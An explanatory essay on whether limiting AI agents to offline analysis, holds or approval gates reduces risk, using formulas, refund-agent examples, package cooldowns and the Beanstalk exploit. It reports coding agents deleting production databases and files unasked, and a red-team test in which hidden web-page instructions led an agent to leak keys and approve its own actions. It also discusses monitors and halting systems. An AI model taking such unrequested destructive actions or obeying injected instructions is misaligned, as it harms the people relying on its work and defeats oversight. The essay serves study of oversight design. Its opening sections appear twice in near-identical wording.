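# Does restricting AI systems to offline analysis rather than live action reduce risk?

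## What does it mean to keep an AI system offline?

Keeping an AI system offline means either limiting it to existing records or delaying its actions, so that nothing it produces takes effect immediately. A hospital might let software read yesterday's scans but not adjust a drip, and a bank might hold a transfer ordered by an AI system until the next morning. Developers, regulators and courts often treat such arrangements as safer than letting the system act immediately. The possibilities range from *live action*, where the output takes effect immediately, with no pause in which someone could stop it, to *offline analysis*, where the system works on existing records and cannot change anything outside its own report. Much of what is called "offline" falls between the two.

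### Agents, monitors and three restrictions

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasizes that a model directs its own steps and tool use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, published with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes agents that reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention.

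Whether an AI system is live or offline depends mostly on its tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of expense claims, where the company's model Claude can read a receipt without tools but needs them to file it.

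A monitor is a second system, either another AI model or a set of fixed rules, that watches what an agent does. A *blocking monitor* checks an action before it runs and can stop it. An *after-the-fact monitor* reads the record of actions the agent has already taken.

Operators restrict agents in three common ways. A *review-only* limit lets the system read and recommend but not act. Under *batch processing*, the operator collects inputs or proposed actions and handles them together at set intervals, such as every night. *Delayed execution* holds each action in a queue for a fixed time, then carries it out unless someone has cancelled it.

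Two of these are much older than AI agents. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces. At one level the computer suggests a single course of action, at the next it carries out the suggestion if a human approves, and at the one above that it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Review-only matches the first of these three levels and delayed execution the third. If nobody responds, the system acts at the veto level but not at the approval level. Batch processing isn't on the scale, because the scale ranks who decides, and a batch schedule determines only when the work gets done.

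A system that needs human approval before it acts differs from a review-only system, though the two can look alike. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a level, A1, at which a system may analyse, recommend and draft proposals but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At the next level, A2, the system carries out consequential actions once a human has approved them. If a shop's staff click "approve" and its agent then sends the money, the shop has an A2 system, because the agent is able to pay but a rule requires it to wait. Some designs remove the model's ability to act. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the model that reasons and the program that executes in separate processes.

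### Four properties under one word

A system described as offline can differ from a live one in any of four ways: when its output takes effect, what authority it has, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how recent its data are.

An AI agent's authority has two parts, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes. The *action space* is what the agent can reach through its tools and permissions, and *autonomy* is how independently it acts within that space. A review-only limit removes tools from the action space, whereas an approval step leaves the tools in place and lowers autonomy. Neither part depends on how capable the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can vary while capability stays constant, so they could limit a very strong model to review or give a weak one full access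 to a payment system.

*Reversibility* means that someone can undo the effects of an action as well as the action itself. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five classes: R0 (no outside effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable), R3 (hard to recover) and R4 (irreversible). Exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition rules out most communication. Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4 even if the message can be deleted.

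Changes to an agent's memory are easier to undo than changes to the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an operator can always roll back the agent's context by truncating it, while changes to its environment can be only partly undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that the ability to undo outside effects, such as payments, was the rarest form of rollback in the systems it surveyed.

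Estimates of how often agents do irreversible things depend on whether one counts tool calls or tools. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools, found that 203 of them change something, and labelled 115 of those irreversible. Both figures can be right, since agents may use most of their calls to read or to make edits they can undo, but I would treat both as rough.

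## What does it mean to keep an AI system offline?

Keeping an AI system offline means confining it to existing records or delaying its actions, so that nothing it produces takes effect immediately. A hospital might let software read yesterday's scans but not adjust a drip, and a bank might hold a transfer ordered by an AI system until the next morning. Developers, regulators and courts often treat such arrangements as safer than letting the system act immediately. In *live action*, the system's output takes effect at once, with no pause in which someone could stop it. In *offline analysis*, the system works on existing records and cannot change anything outside its own report. Much of what is called "offline" falls somewhere between these two extremes.

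### Agents, monitors and three restrictions

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of the term. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition focuses on a model directing its own steps and tool use. *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes agents that reason, plan, decide and act without human intervention.

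Whether an AI system is live or offline depends mainly on its tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of expense claims, where the company's model Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it without tools.

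A monitor is a separate AI model or set of fixed rules that checks what an agent does. A *blocking monitor* checks an action before it runs and can stop it. An *after-the-fact monitor* reviews the record of actions the agent has already taken.

Operators commonly restrict agents in three ways. A *review-only* limit lets the agent read and recommend but not act. Under *batch processing*, the operator collects inputs or proposed actions and handles them together at set intervals, such as nightly. *Delayed execution* holds each action in a queue for a fixed time, then carries it out unless someone has cancelled it.

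Two of these arrangements, review-only and delayed execution, are much older than AI agents. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, most of which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces. At one level the computer suggests a single course of action, at the next it carries out the suggestion if a human approves, and at the one above that it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. Review-only belongs at the suggestion level and delayed execution at the veto level. If nobody responds, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a system that faces only a veto acts. Batch processing has no place on the scale, because the scale ranks who decides and a batch schedule determines only when the work is done.

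A system that needs human approval to act is easy to confuse with a review-only system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a level, A1, at which a system may analyse, recommend and draft proposals but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At the next level, A2, the system carries out consequential actions after a human approves them. If a shop's agent sends money once staff click "approve", it is an A2 system, because it is able to send the money even though a rule requires it to wait. Some designs remove the reasoning model's ability to act. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) does this by running the model and the program that executes actions in separate processes.

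### Four properties under one word

"Offline" can describe any of four things about an AI system: when its output takes effect, what authority it has, whether anyone can undo the effects, and how recent its data are.

Authority has two parts, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps separate. The *action space* is what the agent can reach through its tools and permissions, and *autonomy* is how independently it acts. A review-only limit removes tools from the action space, whereas an approval step leaves the tools in place and lowers autonomy. Neither part depends on the model's capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can vary while capability stays constant, so a very capable model can be limited to review and a weak one can have full access to a payment system.

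*Reversibility* means that someone can undo the effects of an action as well as the action itself. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five classes: R0 (no outside effect), R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable), R3 (hard to recover) and R4 (irreversible). Exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition rules out most communication. Deleting a message does not make its readers forget it, so Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete the message.

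Changes to an agent's memory are easier to undo than changes to the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an operator can always roll back the agent's context by truncating it, while changes to the outside environment can be rolled back only in part. In the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback of any kind was the rarest capability, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment was rarer still.

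How common irreversible actions appear depends on whether one counts the tool calls agents make or the tools available to them. Of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. The two figures are compatible, since an agent may have many irreversible tools but seldom call them. Both figures rely on uncertain judgments. Claude classified the calls, and when Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the catalogue, and nearly all the others were more severe.

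Freshness is how old the data is when the output takes effect. It is the only property that going offline usually makes worse.

A fifth meaning of "offline", having no internet connection, is separate from the other four. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, uses the word this way to describe how the company contains models during training and testing. A controller on an isolated factory network is offline in this sense but can still open a valve immediately, and an agent limited to review may have access to the web.

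### A refund agent in four settings

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's request, checks it against the order records, and either refuses or tells the payment provider to return the money. A customer asks for a refund at 10:00.

| Setting | When the money moves | Who can send it | Can the shop undo it? | Age of the data by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
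| Live | Within seconds | The agent | Only with help from the customer or the bank | Seconds |
| One-hour hold | 11:00, unless someone cancels | The agent | Freely until 11:00, then as for live | One hour |
| Nightly batch, using a midnight copy of the records | About 02:00 | The agent | As for live | About two hours |
| Review-only | When an employee pays | The employee | As for live | However long the recommendation has waited |

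When the agent runs live, its payments fail two of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions. The shop has a record of the earlier state, but it cannot take the money back on its own, and the customer has seen the payment and may have spent it. A wrongful refusal is no easier to correct. Paying a week later returns the money but does not undo a rent payment the customer missed in the meantime, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund alone does not show that a mistake's consequences have a limit.

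The one-hour hold delays the agent's refunds but doesn't change its authority to issue them. It also means the agent's data is an hour older when the refund goes out, unless the system checks the order again before paying. A refund is still as hard to reverse once sent, but there is nothing to reverse before 11:00. This benefit depends on what the hold covers. If it doesn't cover emails, the agent can still promise the customer the money at 10:00, and sending that promise is a live action.

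The nightly batch changes when refunds are paid and how current the data is. A customer who withdraws a request at 00:30 still gets the refund, because the midnight copy does not show the withdrawal. Whether the batch gives anyone a chance to step in depends on what the shop collects. If it collects requests, and the agent decides and pays in a single run at 02:00, the system is still acting live, only at night and on many refunds together. If the agent decides during the day and the shop collects its proposed payments, a refund proposed at 10:00 is visible for sixteen hours before it is paid, but one proposed at 01:59 is visible for only a minute.

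Limiting an AI system to review changes who has the authority to make a payment. It doesn't necessarily change the timing much, since an employee may pay within seconds of reading the system's recommendation. The system may also be using fully up-to-date data, and a payment made by a person is no easier to reverse than one made by the system.

### Three benefits and two kinds of harm

The argument for these restrictions is that they give people time to notice a mistake and time to stop it, and that they leave the decision to a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides intervention into four steps (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and notes that once other people or systems have acted on a harmful output, stopping its source may not undo the earlier consequences. All four steps therefore have to fit within the *intervention window*, the time between when an action can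 first be seen and when its harm can no longer be prevented.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) uses the same term for agents that operate phones, and measures the window in steps. In its example, a user asks for a money transfer, and the agent looks up the right recipient's number at step 2. The window opens at step 6, when the agent selects someone else, though nothing in the user's request explains the change. It closes at step 9, when the agent presses "Confirm" and the transfer goes through.

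A safeguard that acts after an AI system's action has taken effect may still be useful, but it cannot prevent that action. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises this objection to a plan to shut down a coding agent once reviewers confirm that it is scheming, because its code may already have reached a product by then. The proposed solution is to keep the agent's code from being deployed anywhere important until it passes review. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) make the same point about human approval in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, writing that a checkpoint that appears after the payment "records consent too late".

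The benefits do not always occur together. Holding actions in a queue allows time for review, but no person has decided anything if nobody reads the queue. With a review-only system, a person is involved but may have only four seconds to review an action. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but this figure does not show whether that human could have stopped the action.

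All three benefits concern *harm from acting*, such as sending money to the wrong account or wiping the startup's production database, as an AI coding assistant did in July 2025. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) opens with that incident. A system can also cause *harm from knowing*, by learning or revealing something. The review-only refund agent cannot move money, but it reads names, addresses and purchases, some of which reveal an illness or a pregnancy. It can also write a list of customers it suspects of fraud, and a hold on payments does not prevent that.

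Reading data can be rated riskier than taking action. When Anthropic had Claude score its sample of tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2. These are a model's estimates, and some of the calls may have been simulations, but the ordering suggests that a system isn't safe just because it only looks things up. Designs that control what a system executes tend not to address harm from information. Fokou explicitly excludes harmful content and an agent's persuasion of its user from what *PARALLAX* defends against. Surveillance law, which has separate categories for stored and live communications, deals largely with the harm caused when someone obtains information.

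### Why monitors raise the question twice

An agent can be live or offline, and so can its monitor, and the monitor's value depends on the timing of both. In March 2026 IT Brief UK reported on a monitor that OpenAI runs over its internal coding agents. The monitor reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction and passes suspicious cases to people. If a monitor that fast covered the live refund agent, it would flag a bad payment up to half an hour after the money had gone. With the one-hour hold, the same monitor would report by 10:30, leaving staff at least half an hour to cancel the payment.

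A monitor fast enough to intervene live raises a different problem, because its false alarms can interrupt legitimate work. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor made of 847 fixed rules on coding agents. It flagged 86% of the runs in which the agent went wrong, but more than three-quarters of its alerts fired on harmless steps, before the agent had done anything wrong. In a log, such alerts waste a reviewer's time. If each one stopped the agent, the monitor would mostly be ending legitimate work, and in the shop it would be blocking refunds that customers were owed. Training can reduce both false alarms and missed violations. Zhang and colleagues trained a small monitor to recognise the intervention window, which cut its rate of premature intervention from 58.6% to 5.2% and raised the share of violations it intercepted from 64.5% to 76.2%, though nearly a quarter still got through.

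The ability to stop a model also has to survive faults in the monitoring system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That doesn't include the time needed to detect and understand the problem. If Control Room itself goes down, it also stops model output, so a fault in the safeguard can interrupt work that had nothing wrong with it. Such interruptions are probably a minor problem for research jobs, but they would be more serious for an agent that people rely on from minute to minute.

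A monitor can also do harm by exposing private information, because it has to see what it checks. Most phone monitors before *MobileGrail* ran on remote servers and sent the provider every screen the agent visited, including payments, private messages and medical records. Zhang and colleagues run theirs on the phone, where a compressed version takes a median of 4.7 seconds to judge an action. The agent can't take the action until then, so even this live monitor causes a short delay.

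## When does a delay before an action prevent harm?

A delay prevents harm only if someone notices the problem and stops the action before the delay ends. The shop's one-hour hold doesn't help if the monitor flags a wrong refund at 10:57, an employee needs five minutes to cancel it, and the money goes out at 11:00. If nobody recognises the refund as wrong, the hold only postpones the payment by an hour.

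### The arithmetic of a hold

A hold of length D can work only if detection time, T, plus response time, R, is less than D. Detection time runs from when the action becomes visible to when a checker flags it, and response time runs from the flag to when the cancellation takes effect. The checker must also be able to recognise the problem at all, which has probability c.

T varies from case to case. A simple assumption is that it follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that a problem still unnoticed has the same chance of coming to light in the next minute however long it has been waiting. The chance that the hold prevents the harm is then

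P = c(1 − exp(−(D − R)/m)) if D is greater than R, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose m is 30 minutes, R is 35 seconds and c is 0.6, so the checker would recognise six in ten problems if it had unlimited time. A nine-second hold gives no protection, because the response alone takes 35 seconds. With a one-hour hold, (D − R)/m is 1.98, and the chance of prevention is 0.6 × 0.86, or about 0.52. A one-day hold raises that chance only to 0.60.

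The longer hold adds so little because the checker finds most of what it will ever find in the first hour. What is left halves every 21 minutes. The first hour contributes 0.52, the second 0.07, and the remaining 22 about 0.01. After that, only a better checker helps. Raising c from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the one-hour figure from 0.52 to 0.78, more than any extension of the hold could achieve. For a human checker, c depends on how well people recognise an agent's errors.

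The exponential assumption overstates the benefit of holds that run while no reviewer is working. If the shop's only reviewer starts at nine, a one-hour hold that begins at three in the morning prevents nothing, whereas a ten-hour hold leaves the reviewer four hours to act. Such a shop should measure its holds in working hours.

A blocking monitor holds an action until it finishes checking, rather than for a fixed time, so the delay lasts as long as detection takes and the chance of prevention is c. A requirement for human approval works the same way. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a control system for company agents with six kinds of intervention besides allowing or denying an action, including pausing the agent and deferring an action until some condition holds. The design also fails closed, meaning that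 an action proceeds only if every control that applies to it allows it. A timed hold, which lets the action through if nobody responds, fails open. The drawback of failing closed is that work stops whenever the reviewer is away.

### Accidents that take seconds

Some agents have caused accidents too quickly for anyone to react. In April 2026 an agent wiped the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task. According to its own later explanation, it deleted the data to fix a credential mismatch, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It reportedly had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission, but the rule was evidently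 only an instruction to the model, since it didn't block the deletion.

The second case is less certain because it rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer alleged in September 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

If there is no hold, D is the time the accident takes. With the same values of m, R and c as before, the chance of stopping a deletion before it finishes is zero if it takes nine seconds and about 0.02 if it takes 103 seconds.

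OpenAI's halting system shows how fast a well-equipped developer can stop a model. Its 35-second limit, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also gave in November 2026, is nearly four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took and about a third as long as the file deletion. This compares only speed, because OpenAI built the system for its own research jobs, not for customers' coding agents. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the lag comes from a cache in the check on whether a model has permission to run, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. But the 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, so even an instant halt would have saved the PocketOS database only if someone had given the order within nine seconds. Halting a model also doesn't recall a command it has already sent.

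A halt does more good when damage builds up gradually. If the 48,218 files disappeared at an even pace, a halt ordered at the first deletion would have saved about 32,000 of them, while one ordered after 68 seconds would have saved none. The formula treats harm as all or nothing, so it understates the value of a fast response to this sort of accident.

Most of the time needed to stop an AI system passes before anyone orders the halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detects concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. If both stages take the full 30 minutes and the halt takes the full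 35 seconds, a one-hour delay would end 35 seconds before the output stopped.

The response can take much longer than that. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September 2026, in the incident that led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. Most of the delay evidently came after the review began. With m still at 30 minutes and c at 0.6, the response time changes the chance of prevention as follows.

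| Hold, or time the accident takes | R = 35 seconds | R = 30 minutes 35 seconds | R = 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 103 seconds | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 1 day | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An operator with slow responders therefore has a reason to choose a longer hold, up to a few hours. The alternative, faster detection and response, costs money. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

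### Waiting while other people look

Software developers have tested long holds in practice, and the results look much better than the table suggests. Most programs depend on packages that other people write and publish in public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. An attacker who steals a package maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious version and wait for automated tools to pull it into thousands of projects before anyone notices (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). In November 2025 the software engineer William Woodruff argued for "dependency cooldowns", which means refusing to install any new version until it has been public for some minimum time.

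Woodruff examined ten such attacks. Nesbitt reports that the attacker's window lasted less than a week in eight of them, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked those eight. Willison writes in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that the window is often only a few hours. The August 2025 attack on the Nx package provides values for T and R. According to Schneider in *Dependency cooldowns*, the malicious versions appeared on npm at 22:32 UTC, someone alerted npm at 02:44, and npm removed them all within an hour. Detection took 4 hours 12 minutes and the response less than 60 minutes, so any hold longer than about five and a quarter hours would have kept the malicious versions out. Thousands of developers who had no hold lost passwords and access keys before the versions were removed.

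Woodruff's figures are better evidence about T than about c, because all ten attacks were caught, and a malicious package that nobody has noticed can't appear in such a list. The figures also fit the exponential assumption badly. If detection times were exponential and eight in ten attacks lasted less than a week, half would last more than three days, which is hard to reconcile with a typical window of a few hours. People probably find most malicious releases on the first day, while a few stay up much longer. Ten cases are too few to estimate how long a cooldown would need to be to catch those.

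Cooldowns work without any effort from the person who waits, because other people install the new version, security companies scan it, and the registry removes it if it is bad. Woodruff called cooldowns free, easy and incredibly effective, but the pseudonymous blogger insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, accepts only that they are easy and doubts that they are a real solution. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that the method uses everyone without a cooldown as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", who get hacked so that the others can be warned. If everybody waited a week, there would be no victims in the first week to raise the alarm.

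How much that matters depends on who finds the malicious releases. Scanners can find them without anyone being harmed first, but scanners such as GuardDog, which looks for signs of malicious code before installation, catch only what they have rules for, according to Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns*. A universal cooldown would still stop the attacks that scanners recognise, but it would lose the warnings that now come from victims. Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release before anyone can install it. That is fairer, but it leaves detection entirely to scanners and people who read the code. An attacker who knows the length of the wait could also get past it by writing code that looks harmless until the wait is over.

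Package managers have nevertheless adopted cooldowns quickly. Willison (2026) lists cooldown settings in Bun from October 2025, Deno and uv from December, pip from January 2026 and npm from February. Nesbitt writes that Seth Larson, who asked for the article, aims to bring responses to automated attacks "back into the realm of human intervention".

A hold on an AI agent's actions has the same aim but usually lacks the early adopters, because nobody else receives the shop's wrong refund first and complains about it. While the refund waits in the queue, only people the shop has assigned to look can find the mistake. If it has assigned nobody, a week's hold prevents no more harm than a minute's. The shop could create early adopters by paying a few refunds from each batch and holding the rest until it has heard from those customers. This works only for mistakes that the first few customers would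 notice and report, and few people report being refunded too much.

### The Beanstalk vote

A waiting period can also fail even when the people it is meant to help can see what is happening. Beanstalk was a cryptocurrency project that issued a token meant to be worth one dollar and let its depositors vote on changes to its code. According to CertiK's *revisiting beanstalk farms exploit*, a proposal could take effect through an emergency route on two main conditions: 24 hours had to have passed since someone submitted it, and it needed at least two-thirds of the vote.

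In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal, disguised as a plan to donate money to Ukraine, that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker's own wallet. The developers noticed the proposal and "thought it was very strange", according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, but they didn't realise that an attack was under way. A day after submitting the proposal, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, a type of loan that the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The money bought 79% of the votes, according to Halborn's *explained the beanstalk hack april 2022*, and the attacker immediately used them to pass the proposal and empty the project's accounts. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million of users' other assets. The team shut off voting and paused the project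 only after the money had gone.

In the formula, D was 24 hours, which was plenty, and the team's quick action afterwards suggests that R was not the obstacle either. The problem was c, because the developers saw the proposal in time and found it odd but did not recognise it as an attack. A second day would probably have changed little, since the fake donation would have looked no more suspicious.

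The 24-hour hold was also in the wrong place, because it began before the vote, when the proposal still looked harmless. The attacker then borrowed the money, won the vote and carried out the theft in one transaction, so nobody had time to see that a stranger controlled more than three-quarters of the votes. Had the hold begun after the vote, everyone could have seen that a very strange proposal had won by a wide margin, and had a day to stop it. The placement of a hold also matters for an AI agent that works in many small steps. A hold on the final payment may come at the right point, but if the hold is on the plan and every step then runs immediately, there is no time to react to what the agent does along the way.

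### What waiting costs

Delays hold up good actions as well as bad ones, and the good actions are usually far more numerous. Delays do the most harm when they hold up urgent repairs. Datadog Security Labs points out that a cooldown on new releases does not protect against code that is insecure by accident, such as the Spring4Shell flaw in a widely used Java framework, because the flawed version has often been public for longer than any waiting period. The repair is a new release, so a strict seven-day cooldown keeps the flawed version in place for a week after the repair comes out, while attackers can read the announcement.

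Systems that delay actions usually make an exception for emergencies. For example, Willison notes that the package manager uv lets users override the cooldown for individual packages. But an exception for urgent actions can also let harmful ones through faster, as when Beanstalk's attacker used the emergency route. An AI agent that can label its own actions as urgent can bypass the delay for any action.

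The cost of waiting also limits how long a sensible hold can be. Suppose that a fraction p of an agent's actions is harmful, that each harmful action loses L, and that each hour of waiting costs k per action. Extending the hold is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the extra wait, and the balance tips at

D = R + m ln(pLc/(km)).

Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong, each wrong refund loses the shop $200, and each hour of waiting costs ten cents in customer goodwill. With m, R and c as before, the best hold is about 1.6 hours. If waiting costs a dollar an hour, the best hold drops to 27 minutes, and at three dollars an hour the shop does better with no hold. These figures are invented, but the best hold depends on k, the hourly cost of waiting, so using one hold for every action makes little sense. k differs by many orders of magnitude between a refund that can wait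 overnight and an order to shut a leaking valve.

Decisions can also become outdated during a delay, as with the refund that the nightly batch paid after the customer had withdrawn the request. Checking the facts again before acting helps, but if the agent then changes the action, nobody has reviewed the new version. A hold protects against errors only if people had the chance to inspect the action that finally runs. Something similar may have happened with Beanstalk. Omniscia, which audited Beanstalk's code, indicated that the attacker exploited code that differed from what it had examined, though the developers disputed this, according to Blockworks.

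Batches add another danger because they release many errors together. Suppose a misread rule leads the refund agent to propose a hundred wrong refunds in a day. If the shop pays refunds one at a time, the first complaint or alert may stop the rest. If it pays them all at 02:00, they all go out before anyone can complain. A reviewer who judged each refund separately before payment, with a 0.6 chance of recognising each error, would stop about sixty. A reviewer who made one judgment about the whole batch would have a 0.6 chance of stopping all hundred and a 0.4 chance of stopping none. The average number stopped is the same, but it is far more likely that all hundred get through. Reviewing refunds as a batch can also help, because a hundred similar refunds side by side may look wrong when any single one would not, and in that case c goes up.

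### Undoing the command and undoing its consequences

If a hold fails or none was in place, the only option left is repair. *Rollback* returns a system to an earlier state, for example by restoring a database from a copy. *Compensation* leaves the original action in place and adds another to make up for it, such as asking for a payment back or replacing a stolen password. Tallam counts rollback among the six interventions, alongside pausing and deferring, but unlike those two, it comes after the action has taken effect.

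Rollback can fully restore a system and still leave much of the harm in place. PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion, but during a 30-hour weekend outage, the rental businesses that used its software lost access to customer records and bookings, according to Mallett. Restoring the database brought back the reservations, but it was too late to help any customer who had arrived on Saturday when staff couldn't find the booking. In the Nx attack, npm removed the malicious packages within an hour of the alert, but the attackers still had the keys they had already copied. Developers could replace every key, but this would protect them only from then on.

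Repairing harm afterwards can reduce the expected loss more than extending the hold. If a hold prevents harm with probability P, and repair recovers a fraction r of the loss L, the expected loss from a harmful action is (1 − P)(1 − r)L. With the one-hour hold from earlier, P is 0.52, so a mistake that would cost $100 costs $48 on average if no repair is possible. Extending the hold to a day reduces that to $40, and extending it further doesn't reduce it any more. Keeping the one-hour hold and recovering half the loss reduces it to $24.

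However, the fraction r shrinks over time as other people act on the changed state. After the Beanstalk theft, the attacker quickly began moving the stolen ether, another cryptocurrency, into a service that obscures where money comes from. Detecting an action early therefore has some value even when it is too late to prevent it.

Published descriptions of agents give little sign that developers have planned how to repair damage. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources from 2020 onward, chosen for having enough detail to show how the systems run. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, 6 the points at which someone could stop the agent, and 2 recovery. Developers may have recovery tools that they don't write about, and the count doesn't measure how well any of these tools work. But a customer who reads the documentation before giving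 an agent access to a database would usually learn how its actions are recorded, not how to reverse them.

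## Do people catch mistakes when an agent's actions wait for approval?

People miss most dangerous actions when an agent asks them to approve one command after another. In one test, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of them. Reviewers do better when they can see what led up to an action and what it will cause, but in a smaller study they still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. In the prevention formula, c is the share of dangerous actions that reviewers catch. If c is 0.136 instead of 0.6, a one-hour hold would prevent about 12% of harm instead of 52%.

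### How an approval gate works

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe the approval gate in a research prototype from Microsoft for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The user first reads the agent's plan, which they can edit, and nothing runs until they accept it. After that, every action the agent proposes goes through an "action guard":

1. The developers have labelled each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling never is, and clicking a button may be, since a click can open a menu or place an order.
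2. An action labelled "never" runs immediately. For one labelled "always", the user gets a prompt and approves or rejects it.
3. For an action labelled "maybe", a language model reads the proposal and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

If the model wrongly takes a click for harmless, nobody gets the chance to object.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to copy out private security keys and to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions. An approval system therefore also needs to block the agent from using the approval controls.

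These tests provide little evidence about human judgment. The default settings combined the action guard with plan approval, isolated containers and a browser that held none of the user's passwords, so an attack could fail without anyone making a good decision. Nobody measured how often a user would have rejected a harmful action.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails, but six of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official site, but said "I'm just gonna trust it".

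### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users accept nearly every permission prompt, 93% according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous.

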